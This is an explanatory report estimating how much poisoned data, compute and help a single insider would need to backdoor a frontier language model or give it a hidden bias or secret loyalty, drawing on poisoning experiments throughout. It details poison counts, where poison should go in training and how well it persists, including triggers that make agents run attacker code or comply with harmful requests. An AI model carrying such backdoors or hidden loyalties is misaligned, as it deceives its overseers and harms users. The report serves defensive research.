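# How much data and computing a single insider would need to change a frontier AI model's behavior

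## What would a single insider be trying to change, and where?

A large language model is a program that produces text using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training process adjusts the weights until the model's output fits a very large body of examples, so the examples largely determine how the model behaves. A person can therefore add or alter training material so that the model learns something its developer did not intend, which is called data poisoning. Much of the research on poisoning deals with outsiders who tamper with web pages that a developer may later collect, but an employee of the company that trains the model works much closer to the training process. How much could one employee change a model's behavior at a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable models of its time?

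Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents implanted a simple hidden behavior in models of every size they tested. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model means an impractical amount of text. One person can produce 250 documents, but whether that person can change a commercial model in a way worth the trouble depends largely on what they want the model to do and which part of the training they can alter.

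### From raw text to a released model

Companies publish little about the size of each training stage, so the best figures come from Olmo, a family of fully open models built by the research institute Ai2. Its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the usual order of the stages. The sizes below come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows Olmo 3's post-training procedure, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the smaller OLMo 2 1B.

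| Stage | Published size |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens (Olmo 3) |
| Midtraining and long-context training | 150 billion tokens (Olmo 3) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.1 million examples (Olmo 3 procedure); 861,812 (OLMo 2 1B) |
| Preference training | 150,000 pairs (Olmo 3 procedure); 371,767 (OLMo 2 1B) |
| Reinforcement learning | 29,689 prompts, then 7,499 (OLMo 2 1B) |

In pretraining, the first stage, the model receives text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one) and predicts the next token. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a European disclosure for Claude Opus 5, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text across all training stages, the top bracket on the form. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages),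 pages from the company's own crawler, licensed and privately obtained datasets, conversations from users who allow it, physical texts, and text written by other AI models. Anthropic says it may also use data from employees' use of internal-only model versions, so an employee at such a company may contribute training text just by doing their job.

An employee who works on pretraining data could add a dataset, edit documents, or change the software that filters the data. The corpus is too large for people to read in full, so programs do most of the checking. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions deduplication and automatic classification among Anthropic's data-cleaning methods. Midtraining continues the same kind of learning on a smaller and more selective mix of data, which an employee could change in the same ways.

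Post-training comes next and turns a text predictor into an assistant or agent. It uses far fewer tokens than pretraining. All of Olmo 3's post-training came to 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the pretraining figure. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example prompts with the desired answers. An employee could add examples or rewrite the answers in existing ones. Outside contractors often supply this data, so they could do the same. Souly and colleagues note that an adversary might infiltrate these contractors. Researchers have studied the practicality of that much less than that of planting web pages.

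In preference training, a person or another model compares two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Anthropic hires crowd workers for this. The developer can then train the model directly on these pairs, as the Olmo procedure does, or use them to train a reward model that scores answers. An employee could reverse marks, insert pairs or alter the reward model. Altering the reward model has a wider effect than changing a few pairs, because its scores guide all the training that relies on it.

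In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scorer may be a reward model or a program that checks, for example, whether a mathematical result is correct. The developer supplies relatively little of the text, as the last row of the table suggests. An employee could change the prompts and, more importantly, the scoring rule.

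Then the developer releases the model, usually with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of its own chat application improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests there. Some models also run behind classifiers, separate programs that block certain exchanges. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights and differ only in such safeguards. An employee who edits a system prompt can therefore change what users see without poisoning any data or training the model. The edit would be hard to hide, though, because the system prompt is a short text that colleagues can read.

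A behavior introduced during pretraining has to survive more later training than one introduced near the end. The essay *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that an insider is most likely to succeed near the end for this reason, but it also notes that developers keep updating frontier models after release. An insider therefore cannot be sure that no further training will follow.

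### Counts, rates and backdoors

A poisoned example is a training document, conversation or rating that someone inserted or altered to teach the model something its developer did not intend. The poison count is the absolute number of such examples in a training set. The poison rate is their share of the whole set, which researchers measure sometimes in examples and sometimes in tokens. (The two can differ a good deal if the poisoned documents are unusually long or short.)

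Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 10,000 conversations, of which 100, or 1 percent, are poisoned, and then uses a million conversations for its next model. If the attack's success depends on the rate of poisoning, an insider now needs 10,000 poisoned conversations to get the same effect, and the task grows as datasets do. If it depends on the count, 100 are still enough, at a rate of 0.01 percent, and the task stays about the same size with each generation of models.

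Most of the experiments implant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare string of characters, a phrase, or something more abstract such as a topic. Researchers measure a backdoor mainly by its attack success rate, the share of triggered test prompts on which the model shows the implanted behavior. An attacker who wants to stay hidden also needs the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent. Souly and colleagues test for that too, and for whether a cue that merely resembles the trigger sets off the behavior.

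### Four targets, from easy to hard

The simplest change an insider could aim for is a fixed response to a fixed trigger, such as producing gibberish or switching from English to German when the model sees a certain string. The model has to learn only one association, and the result is easy to measure. Such a change has limited use as sabotage, but the well-known low counts of poisoned training examples come from tests of it.

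A harmful action on a trigger is harder to train. The trigger makes the model comply with a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse, or write code with a security flaw. The developer has usually trained the model to do the opposite, so the poisoned examples have to create an exception to that training. Davidson's research note *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* treats a password that removes all of a model's safety guardrails as a serious threat in its own right, and an insider might then use that password to prepare something larger.

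The next target is a slight bias in ordinary answers. It has no trigger, or a very broad one, so the model speaks a little better of one company, government or politician whenever the subject comes up. Each answer may look defensible, and the bias shows only across many answers. Grok 4, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a public example of how this might look, though not of an insider's work. In 2025 it consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions, behavior that xAI described as unintended.

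The most ambitious target is a secret loyalty. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, the principal, without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. The principal could be anyone, including a state or an executive. In the full version, the attacker gives the model a goal and the model decides how to pursue it. As *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* explains, the model then has to recognize opportunities, judge whether acting would be prudent, and choose a suitable action. The loyalty can be triggered by a password or active all the time.

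This order of difficulty is only approximate, because the behaviors differ both in how many situations set them off and in how much the model must choose for itself. A tilt affects many situations but leaves the model little to choose. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) places backdoors and loyalties on a single spectrum. The loyalty in that study, which favored one politician under narrow conditions, took more training to install than a fixed-trigger backdoor under matched conditions. The model still didn't have to make strategic choices of its own, so claims about the far end of the spectrum, where a model would, rest largely on argument.

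One commenter on *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* objects that a large model already knows who the plausible principals are, what they want and how a covert supporter would behave, so training need only connect this knowledge to a cue. The post's author agrees that the model has this knowledge but replies that a lasting disposition to pursue someone's goals differs from knowing those goals, and probably takes more data. Both expect experiments to settle the question. If the commenter is right, the four targets need much more similar amounts of data than they appear to, and evidence that simple triggers need few examples would be a concern for all four.

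### The employee and the stranger

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, define an insider as someone an organization has trusted with access who abuses that trust in a way that could do damage. They attribute the insider's advantage over an outside attacker to trust, legitimate access to valuable assets, knowledge of the organization and its security, and sometimes authority over colleagues.

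An outsider who plants web pages does not know whether a crawler will collect them, whether a filter will discard them, or how later training will change their effect. Outsiders also mostly reach pretraining, though contractors and user feedback may offer other ways in. An employee may know which datasets the company uses and in what proportions, what the filters remove, and when the next run starts. Employees can also reach the later stages, where the datasets are smaller and affect the assistant's behavior more directly.

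The stranger's one large advantage is anonymity. A web page need not carry its writer's real name, whereas an employee works through a named account on systems that may record who added which file and who launched which job. How easily an employee could be traced depends heavily on how good those records are. An employee who gets caught can expect to be fired and perhaps prosecuted, and other developers may refuse to hire them. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives a rough estimate of 500 to 2,000 possible principals, counting all the technical insiders at frontier developers with access to training infrastructure. An investigator could work through a list of that length.

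The two kinds of attacker can also work together. Martin and Mercer think the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile intelligence service. Davidson adds a misaligned AI system as a possible attacker, acting alone or with the others.

Insiders have different powers, so the standard case here is an insider with ordinary access, meaning permission to add training data and run fine-tuning jobs but no sole authority to release a model. This describes a working engineer or researcher and leaves out senior leaders, which is a substantial omission. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that leaders within AI projects present the greatest risk of secret loyalties, especially where obedient AI systems have replaced their staff. An executive who can order a training run and waive a review faces a much easier problem than an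 engineer does, so even if an engineer would find it hard to change a model's behavior, an executive might not.

### Three budgets

What an insider would need can be measured in data, computing and people. The data is the number of poisoned examples. The computing is the processor time the insider must find beyond what the company already uses, including time for any trial runs and tests. The people are the others who would have to help, approve the change or fail to notice it.

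An insider who needs little of one resource may still need a lot of another. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch for their main pretraining experiment, but an insider who adds examples to a run the company has already scheduled needs no extra computing for the training. To find out whether the examples work, though, the insider would have to train and test copies of a model, which can take considerable computing even if the examples are few. Editing a system prompt takes no poisoned data and almost no computing, so the difficulty depends on who else can see or must approve the text.

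One person could produce a large training set without writing much of it. Lamerton and Roger's main training set held 60,237 conversations, far more than 250, but language models generated them. But a set that large would give reviewers more chances to notice something odd.

AI systems may also let an insider use computing in place of accomplices. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that a secret loyalty would probably be too hard for an individual researcher to install without significant help from AI, and predicts that an attacker would direct an automated researcher instead of recruiting colleagues. This is one writer's untested forecast. An insider who did this would have to give the automated researcher instructions in something close to plain language, which the company could read if it kept the logs.

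## How many poisoned documents does it take during pretraining?

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to poison pretraining data and follow the effect into a finished chatbot. The researchers set the size of the attack as a percentage, assuming an attacker who controlled 0.1 percent of the training tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters (weights), each on 100 billion tokens, so the attacker always controlled 100 million tokens.

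The researchers tested four behaviors, each in separate models. In three of them, a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat private instructions it had received, or comply with harmful requests. The fourth had no trigger and made the model favor one product over a rival, or a false fact over the true one. Each model then went through supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The gibberish, the leaked instructions and the planted preferences were all still measurable afterwards. The compliance with harmful requests was not, although the trigger still often made those models answer with nonsense.

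Zhang and colleagues then cut the share of poisoned data for the gibberish behavior tenfold at each step. The behavior clearly survived post-training at 0.001 percent, or 1 million tokens, but 0.0001 percent was too little for a clear effect. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a later run that combined the gibberish and leaked-instruction backdoors with several unrelated experiments in one Olmo model of about a billion parameters. Without the triggers, that model behaved much like the ordinary version.

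Zhang and colleagues thought even an outsider could poison 0.1 percent of a pretraining corpus. Earlier research estimated that someone could tamper with at least 6.5 percent of Wikipedia's tokens, and Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the data for the first Olmo models, so this route alone could reach about 0.27 percent of the corpus. But the estimate depends heavily on which corpus the developer uses. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, the corpus used to pretrain Olmo 3. And 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens is 5.9 billion tokens, a great deal of text for anyone to plant.

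### Seventy-two models

The 2024 experiment could not show whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data, because every model trained on the same amount of text. Souly and colleagues instead increased the data with model size, training models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers call this ratio Chinchilla-optimal, after a 2022 study of how to divide computing between a bigger model and more text. The ratio gives about 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest.

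They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount, which extended the range down to 6 billion tokens and gave eight combinations of model and data. For each combination, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions. They trained each case three times with different random seeds (numbers that determine the chance elements of a run), for a total of 72 models.

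The implanted behavior was again to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, which researchers can measure during pretraining. A test for harmful compliance at that stage would not show whether the poisoning had worked, because a model that has only learned to predict text will continue a harmful passage with or without a trigger.

The researchers gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. Perplexity is roughly the inverse of the probability that a model assigns to the average token, so fluent prose scores low and random characters score very high. They judged that a rise of 50 is enough for a reader to notice that something is wrong. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training in models of every size, but with 100 documents the attack failed in all of them.

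The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, for a total of 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016 percent of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. For the 600-million-parameter model, the share is 0.0035 percent, about 22 times as large. If the attack had required 0.1 percent of the largest model's training data, the attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

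Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts of how the behavior developed during training. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, models of all four sizes behaved normally for about the first fifth of training and then changed together. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to change after seeing between 100 and 150 poisoned documents, whether the full set held 250 or 500. The runs with 100 documents therefore ended at about the point where the change would have started. An attacker who fell slightly short of the necessary number would have had almost no effect on the model.

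The necessary number was only nearly constant. With 250 documents, the smallest model changed last, about three quarters of the way through training, and its perplexity rose by about 240, against 400 to 500 for the two largest. So the model with the highest poison rate showed the weakest effect, the reverse of what one would expect if the rate were what mattered. (Larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.)

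The number of poisoned documents needed held steady as the pretraining corpus grew about 22-fold, from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. Olmo 3's corpus is about 23 times as large as the 260-billion-token one. If the same number of documents were enough at that size, their 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000007 percent of Olmo 3's data. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will continue. The 72 runs show no sign of a limit just above 13 billion parameters, but they can't rule one out.

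### Switching from English to German

Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific behavior than producing gibberish, which only requires the trigger to disrupt the output. They trained a model to switch from English to German when its input contained a trigger. To save computing, they started from Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published copies saved at many points in training. They took the 6.9-billion-parameter version from halfway through its training and continued training it with poisoned data mixed in.

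Training proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights using one batch of data. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples in a poisoned batch (10, 25 or 50 percent) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth). The overall poison rate ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent. When they plotted the attack success rate against the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on so far, the results for the different rates largely overlapped.

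The overlap was somewhat weaker when each batch contained many poisoned examples. The more poisoned examples per batch, the more the model needed in total to learn the behavior. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive updates toward the new behavior, and each batch produces only one update, however many poisoned examples it contains.

They also trained saved copies of Pythia on batches of only poisoned examples. The copies came from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a 143,000-batch run. All three switched languages reliably after four poisoned batches, even though the latest had seen about four times as much clean text as the earliest. Each batch holds 1,024 examples, so four batches hold 4,096, about 16 times the 250 documents that were enough to teach the gibberish behavior. The behaviors differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how many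 more examples are needed when the poison is concentrated in a few batches.

Souly and colleagues also fitted a formula to the Pythia results:

attack success rate = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

Here β is the amount of poison. With β counted in fully poisoned batches, the formula gives a success rate of about 14 percent after one batch, 48 percent after two and 90 percent after four, which agrees with the experiment. The formula has no term for the amount of clean data. The researchers caution that many other formulas could behave similarly over the range they tested.

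Crowding is unlikely to matter for a few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus. At Pythia's batch size, the 13-billion-parameter model's training data would fill about 124,000 batches, so 250 poisoned documents scattered at random would rarely share a batch. Crowding could matter for an attack that needs many more poisoned documents.

The poisoning had little effect on the model's other abilities, and one poisoned copy of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on seven standard benchmarks. Right after dense poisoning, the models sometimes switched languages in response to a cue that only resembled the trigger, but this faded with further clean training.

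### Does the behavior survive the rest of training?

Souly and colleagues measured both behaviors during or soon after poisoning, when a commercial model would still have a good deal of training ahead of it. They then continued pretraining some of the Pythia copies on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. In the copy they poisoned near the end of the run, the success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 clean steps lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The speed of the decline also depended on how the poison was mixed into the training data. The researchers compared only three mixtures and did not draw a general rule from them, partly because one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

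A small amount of training aimed at the behavior weakened it much more. The researchers trained a poisoned Pythia model on 2,000 examples in which the user writes in German and the model answers in English. The attack's success rate dropped almost to zero, whether or not the model had first gone through ordinary instruction training on 52,000 examples.

The researchers meant this to imitate safety training, which teaches a model to give harmless answers to harmful requests. It is a hard test for the backdoor because the new examples oppose the behavior the attacker implanted. Developers routinely train models not to comply with harmful requests, so the test is a reasonable approximation of what would happen to a trigger that makes a model comply. But developers have no particular reason to train against a behavior they haven't thought of.

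Zhang and colleagues' results fit that reading, since harmful compliance was the one behavior that did not last. But the researchers suggest that their models, which had seen only about 5 percent of the full Olmo corpus, may instead have been too weak to learn a coherent harmful answer in the first place. They also cite earlier work in which backdoors survived safety training, but those backdoors came from fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining.

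Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assess whether backdoors survive realistic post-training and that they studied a narrow set of behaviors. They leave open whether more complex behaviors need more data. Anthropic adds that earlier work found it harder to make a model write vulnerable code or drop its safety guardrails than to make it produce gibberish. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to an easy behavior in a model that is not yet ready for release.

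### From gibberish to an agent's actions

About a year later, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) followed a harmful behavior throughout training. Javier Rando and Nicholas Carlini worked on this study and on the 2024 and 2025 ones, so the three are not fully independent.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, using the design of the open Qwen3 models. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the tokens. They then post-trained the models on clean data in the same stages as Olmo 3: supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, preference training on 9,369 pairs, and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks whose results a program can check. This produced command-line agents, which turn requests in ordinary language into commands for a computer to run. The backdoor was meant to make the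 agent issue a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choosing.

They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of characters that does not occur in ordinary text, so an attacker would have to plant it somewhere the agent will read. The other was a kind of file path that occurs naturally in certain users' requests.

They ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts per trigger, and counted a prompt as a success if the attacker's command appeared in at least one of the 32 answers. They chose this measure because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times, across many users, and the attacker needs to succeed only once. They also reported the share of single attempts that succeeded, which is much lower. The table gives averages over three seeds, measured after all post-training.

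| Model size | Ordinary path, any of 32 attempts | Ordinary path, single attempt | Rare string, any of 32 attempts | Rare string, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The backdoor worked unevenly across prompts. If every attempt with the rare string had the same 1.8 percent chance of success, at least one attempt in 32 would succeed 1 − (1 − 0.018)^32 = 44 percent of the time. The measured figure is 10.5 percent. So roughly nine prompts in ten never set off the behavior in 32 attempts, while the others set it off in about one attempt in six. That could be enough for someone who wants to compromise a few machines out of thousands. For someone who needs the model to act on one particular occasion, the single-attempt success rate matters more, and it is about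 50 percent with the ordinary path and 1.8 percent with the rare string.

Results also varied widely between seeds. With the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model ranged from 3.8 to 20.0 percent on the 32-attempt measure. With the ordinary path, the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. An insider who poisons a production run gets only one run, so they can't average out this variation as the researchers could with three.

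Clean post-training did little to remove the backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning increased the share of prompts with the ordinary path on which the largest model gave the attacker's command from 30.2 percent to 92.0 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute this increase to the model learning the conversation format in which the agent works. Preference training and reinforcement learning then left the rate almost unchanged. On ordinary prompts, the finished agents issued the command in at most 0.06 percent of attempts. Unpoisoned models never issued it, and poisoned and unpoisoned models scored about the same on tests of ability.

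The results depended a good deal on how the researchers wrote the poisoned documents. The figures above come from the more effective of two designs. With the other design, at the same 0.1 percent poisoning rate, the largest model reached 3.2 percent on the 32-attempt measure with the ordinary path and 0.0 percent with the rare string. An attacker who chose that design would have used 100 million tokens to almost no effect, and probably could not have learned this without training a model.

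The backdoor got stronger as models grew, and Hu and colleagues expect models at production scale to be at least as vulnerable. But all three sizes were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, which gave the smallest model about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest 25. That difference could have contributed to the trend, along with size.

### The same behavior on a smaller budget

The main agent experiment used 100 million poisoned tokens, about 240 times the 420,000 that made the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. Tokens are a fairer comparison than documents because Hu and colleagues' documents were short, averaging about 200 tokens. The researchers also tried smaller amounts of poisoned data, with one run for each. The table shows their results for the 4-billion-parameter agent after post-training, on the 32-attempt measure.

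| Poisoned tokens | Share of corpus | Experiment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.00005% | Hu and colleagues, ordinary path | 0.0% |
| 420,000 | 0.00016% | Souly and colleagues, gibberish, 13 billion parameters | Worked, before any post-training |
| 500,000 | 0.0005% | Hu and colleagues, rare string | 1.4% |
| 1 million | 0.001% | Zhang and colleagues, gibberish, up to 7 billion parameters | Survived post-training |
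| 10 million | 0.01% | Hu and colleagues, rare string | 0.8% |
| 100 million | 0.1% | Hu and colleagues, rare string | 20.0% (best of three seeds) |

With 500,000 poisoned tokens, slightly more than the gibberish attack needed, the agent issued the harmful command at least once on 1.4 percent of prompts and in 0.07 percent of single attempts. With 20 times as much poison the rate was lower, which the researchers attributed to noise. The agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so a weak backdoor was present, but the attack almost never worked.

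Post-training alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because the gibberish behavior survived post-training at 1 million tokens. The harder behavior seems the more likely cause, though the documents, models and measures also differ. Hu and colleagues say the backdoors in the 2025 study survived fine-tuning and preference training. Souly and colleagues did not show that, and their small test with German questions suggested the opposite.

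Hu and colleagues also tried 250 documents in five runs across the three model sizes and got 0.0 percent each time. This is weaker evidence against the 2025 result than it looks, because their documents are short, and 250 of them hold only about an eighth as many tokens as 250 of the 2025 documents.

It is also unclear whether a constant count applies to the agent behavior at all, because single runs vary so much. With the rare string and 50,000 documents, the 0.6-billion-parameter model reached 0.6 percent on a corpus of 15 billion tokens, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 20.8 percent on 40 billion, and the 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8 percent on 100 billion. Dilution might explain why the largest model did worse than the middle one. But the middle one also did far better here than its average of 4.0 percent in the main experiment, where it had ten times as much poison.

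Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of tokens or a fixed share of the corpus would make a large difference at commercial scale. If 100 million tokens are enough for a corpus of any size, they would make up less than 0.002 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data. If the behavior requires 0.1 percent of the corpus, the attacker would need 5.9 billion tokens. Even 100 million tokens is about 500,000 documents of the length used in the agent study, and colleagues are much more likely to notice that many than 250.

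### A bias without a trigger

An insider who wants to bias a model's ordinary answers can't hide the change behind a trigger, and every later stage of training also affects those answers. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that favored one company over a competitor, using three pairs of companies. They measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a sentence praising the favored company than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 52 and 56 percent, close to the 50 percent that would indicate no preference.

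The largest model trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a poison rate of 0.001 percent came to about 520,000 tokens, again close to the 420,000 of the gibberish attack. This raised the model's score by 11 points, to 63.7 percent. A rate of 0.1 percent, a hundred times as much poison, raised it by 19 points. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on clean conversations, the gains shrank to 2.3 and 2.6 points, so the extra poison had almost no lasting effect.

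The smallest model kept about 40 percent of its bias through fine-tuning at the highest poison rate, and the two largest kept less than 15 percent. In the agent study, by contrast, larger models retained the backdoor better. One possible reason is that clean post-training data never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts the backdoor, while ordinary examples often contradict a general preference. The two studies also used different measures and mostly different model sizes. Zhang and colleagues, using different fine-tuning data, found that false preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. It is still unclear whether a slight bias from pretraining would reach the users of a large model.

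### Getting the documents into the corpus

All of these experiments begin with the poison already in the training set, but getting it there is a large part of the work for an outsider. Graf and colleagues built a method called HalfLife to estimate the odds of doing this by posting comments on public web pages. About 3.4 percent of the pages they sampled had comments, 72 percent of planted comments remained after a program extracted the page's text, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters that clean the corpus. Multiplying these rates gives about 0.13 percent.

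At that rate, an outsider would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 poisoned ones. The real number could be much higher, because the test comments averaged under 40 words, while the 250 documents in the gibberish experiment averaged 1,680 tokens each. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed the signal from gibberish-style poison but left about two thirds of the planted claims.

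An employee with permission to add pretraining data does not face these odds, although the company's filters may still discard some of the documents. When Anthropic published the 250-document result, it argued that the finding helps defenders more than attackers, because attackers had been limited by access to data that a developer would actually use, not by the number of documents. Anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could simply make the page longer. That argument is good for outsiders but weaker for an employee, who may already have the access.

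Employees would also face the other obstacles that Anthropic lists, post-training and defenses aimed at poisoning. It is harder to judge from these experiments how much post-training would hinder them, because Zhang and colleagues, Hu and colleagues, and Graf and colleagues all assumed an attacker who knows little or nothing about the developer's training recipe. An employee who knows the recipe might need less poison, but none of the three groups tested that.

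## How many poisoned examples does it take during fine-tuning?

An insider with ordinary access can reach supervised fine-tuning more directly than pretraining. Fine-tuning experiments also cost much less, so researchers have been able to vary the clean data, the training settings and the position of the poison separately.

### Early counts

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned T5, an older family of language models, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. They used ten tasks with about 500 examples each. In half of the tasks, the model judged whether a text was positive or negative, and in the other half it spotted abusive language. The researchers put between 20 and 400 poisoned examples into five of the ten tasks, which taught the model to treat any text containing a certain name as positive.

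The researchers then tested the models on thirteen tasks they had not trained on, using negative texts that mentioned the name. The models with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters misjudged nearly all of these texts, while their accuracy on ordinary texts did not change. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of these errors as the smallest model.

Those 100 examples were about 2 percent of the training data, and the experiment could not show whether the attack needed that number of examples or that share of the data. Souly and colleagues note that none of the earlier fine-tuning studies they reviewed measured how an attack's success changes with the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Wan and colleagues also ran ten epochs, or passes through the data, so the model trained on each poisoned example ten times.

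*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reported that further fine-tuning can weaken a chat model's refusals, and that even common, harmless datasets do this to a lesser extent. No trigger is involved, so the model becomes more willing to answer harmful requests from anyone. The company's ordinary safety tests could therefore expose an insider who wanted the change to stay hidden. For this reason, later studies include refusals in the training data and check that the model still refuses when the trigger is absent.

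### A hundred times more clean data

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger followed them. Each training set combined harmless instructions with helpful answers, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and compliant answers. The last two groups were always the same size. They varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, trained for one epoch, and ran each condition five times.

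The number of poisoned examples decided whether the attack worked, and the hundredfold increase in data made little difference. As with the Pythia pretraining runs, they fitted a formula to the results:

attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

n is the number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. With no poisoned examples, the formula gives a success rate below 0.1 percent for a set of 1,000. Each poisoned example makes the exponent 14 percent smaller, and as the exponent nears zero, the success rate nears 86 percent. According to the formula, half of the triggered requests succeed with about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000, so the attacker needs about three more when the set is a hundred times larger.

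The formula predicts the trend better than the behavior of any particular model. The researchers tested one model more closely, which was trained on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger, which is above the formula's maximum. It refused all harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and a phrase resembling the trigger rarely made it comply.

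That model also lost ability, answering 75 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, compared with 95 percent for the original Llama. But a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without poison scored only 50 percent, so the fine-tuning, rather than the poison, probably caused the loss. Souly and colleagues suspect that better harmless data would have prevented it. At a company, a drop that large would probably lead someone to investigate the run, whatever the cause.

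The researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The amount of clean data again mattered little, but the model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did. They could not determine why, because OpenAI does not publish how the service trains its models.

They also taught GPT-3.5-turbo to switch from English to German, with training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 question-and-answer pairs. In all three, the success rate passed 80 percent somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. At the largest size, 90 examples are 0.09 percent of the data. (The formula they fitted to these runs would put the 80 percent mark at about 32 to 37 examples, which is too low, perhaps because the published constants are rounded.)

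### Learning rate and position

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, affected the number of poisoned examples needed much more than the clean data did. With GPT-3.5-turbo and 1,000 examples in total, the number needed to pass 80 percent rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest setting. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. An insider who adds data to a run that a colleague configures may therefore need several times more or fewer poisoned examples than expected.

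The position of the poison mattered too. Souly and colleagues compared runs with the poison scattered at random, all at the start, or all at the end. Scattering worked best, and it is what normally happens when a developer shuffles a dataset. Poison at the end worked about as well if there were at least 100 examples and the learning rate stayed constant. When the learning rate fell steadily, as it does in many training schedules, poison at the end did almost nothing, because the last steps barely changed the weights.

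The findings are less clear for poisoned examples placed at the start of fine-tuning. The researchers write that 20 examples were enough at the start but not at the end, and they have no good explanation for this. However, a caption in the same appendix describes poison at the start as mostly ineffective. They do report clearly that enough clean training afterwards removes the backdoor. After 100,000 further clean examples, its success rate had dropped almost to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

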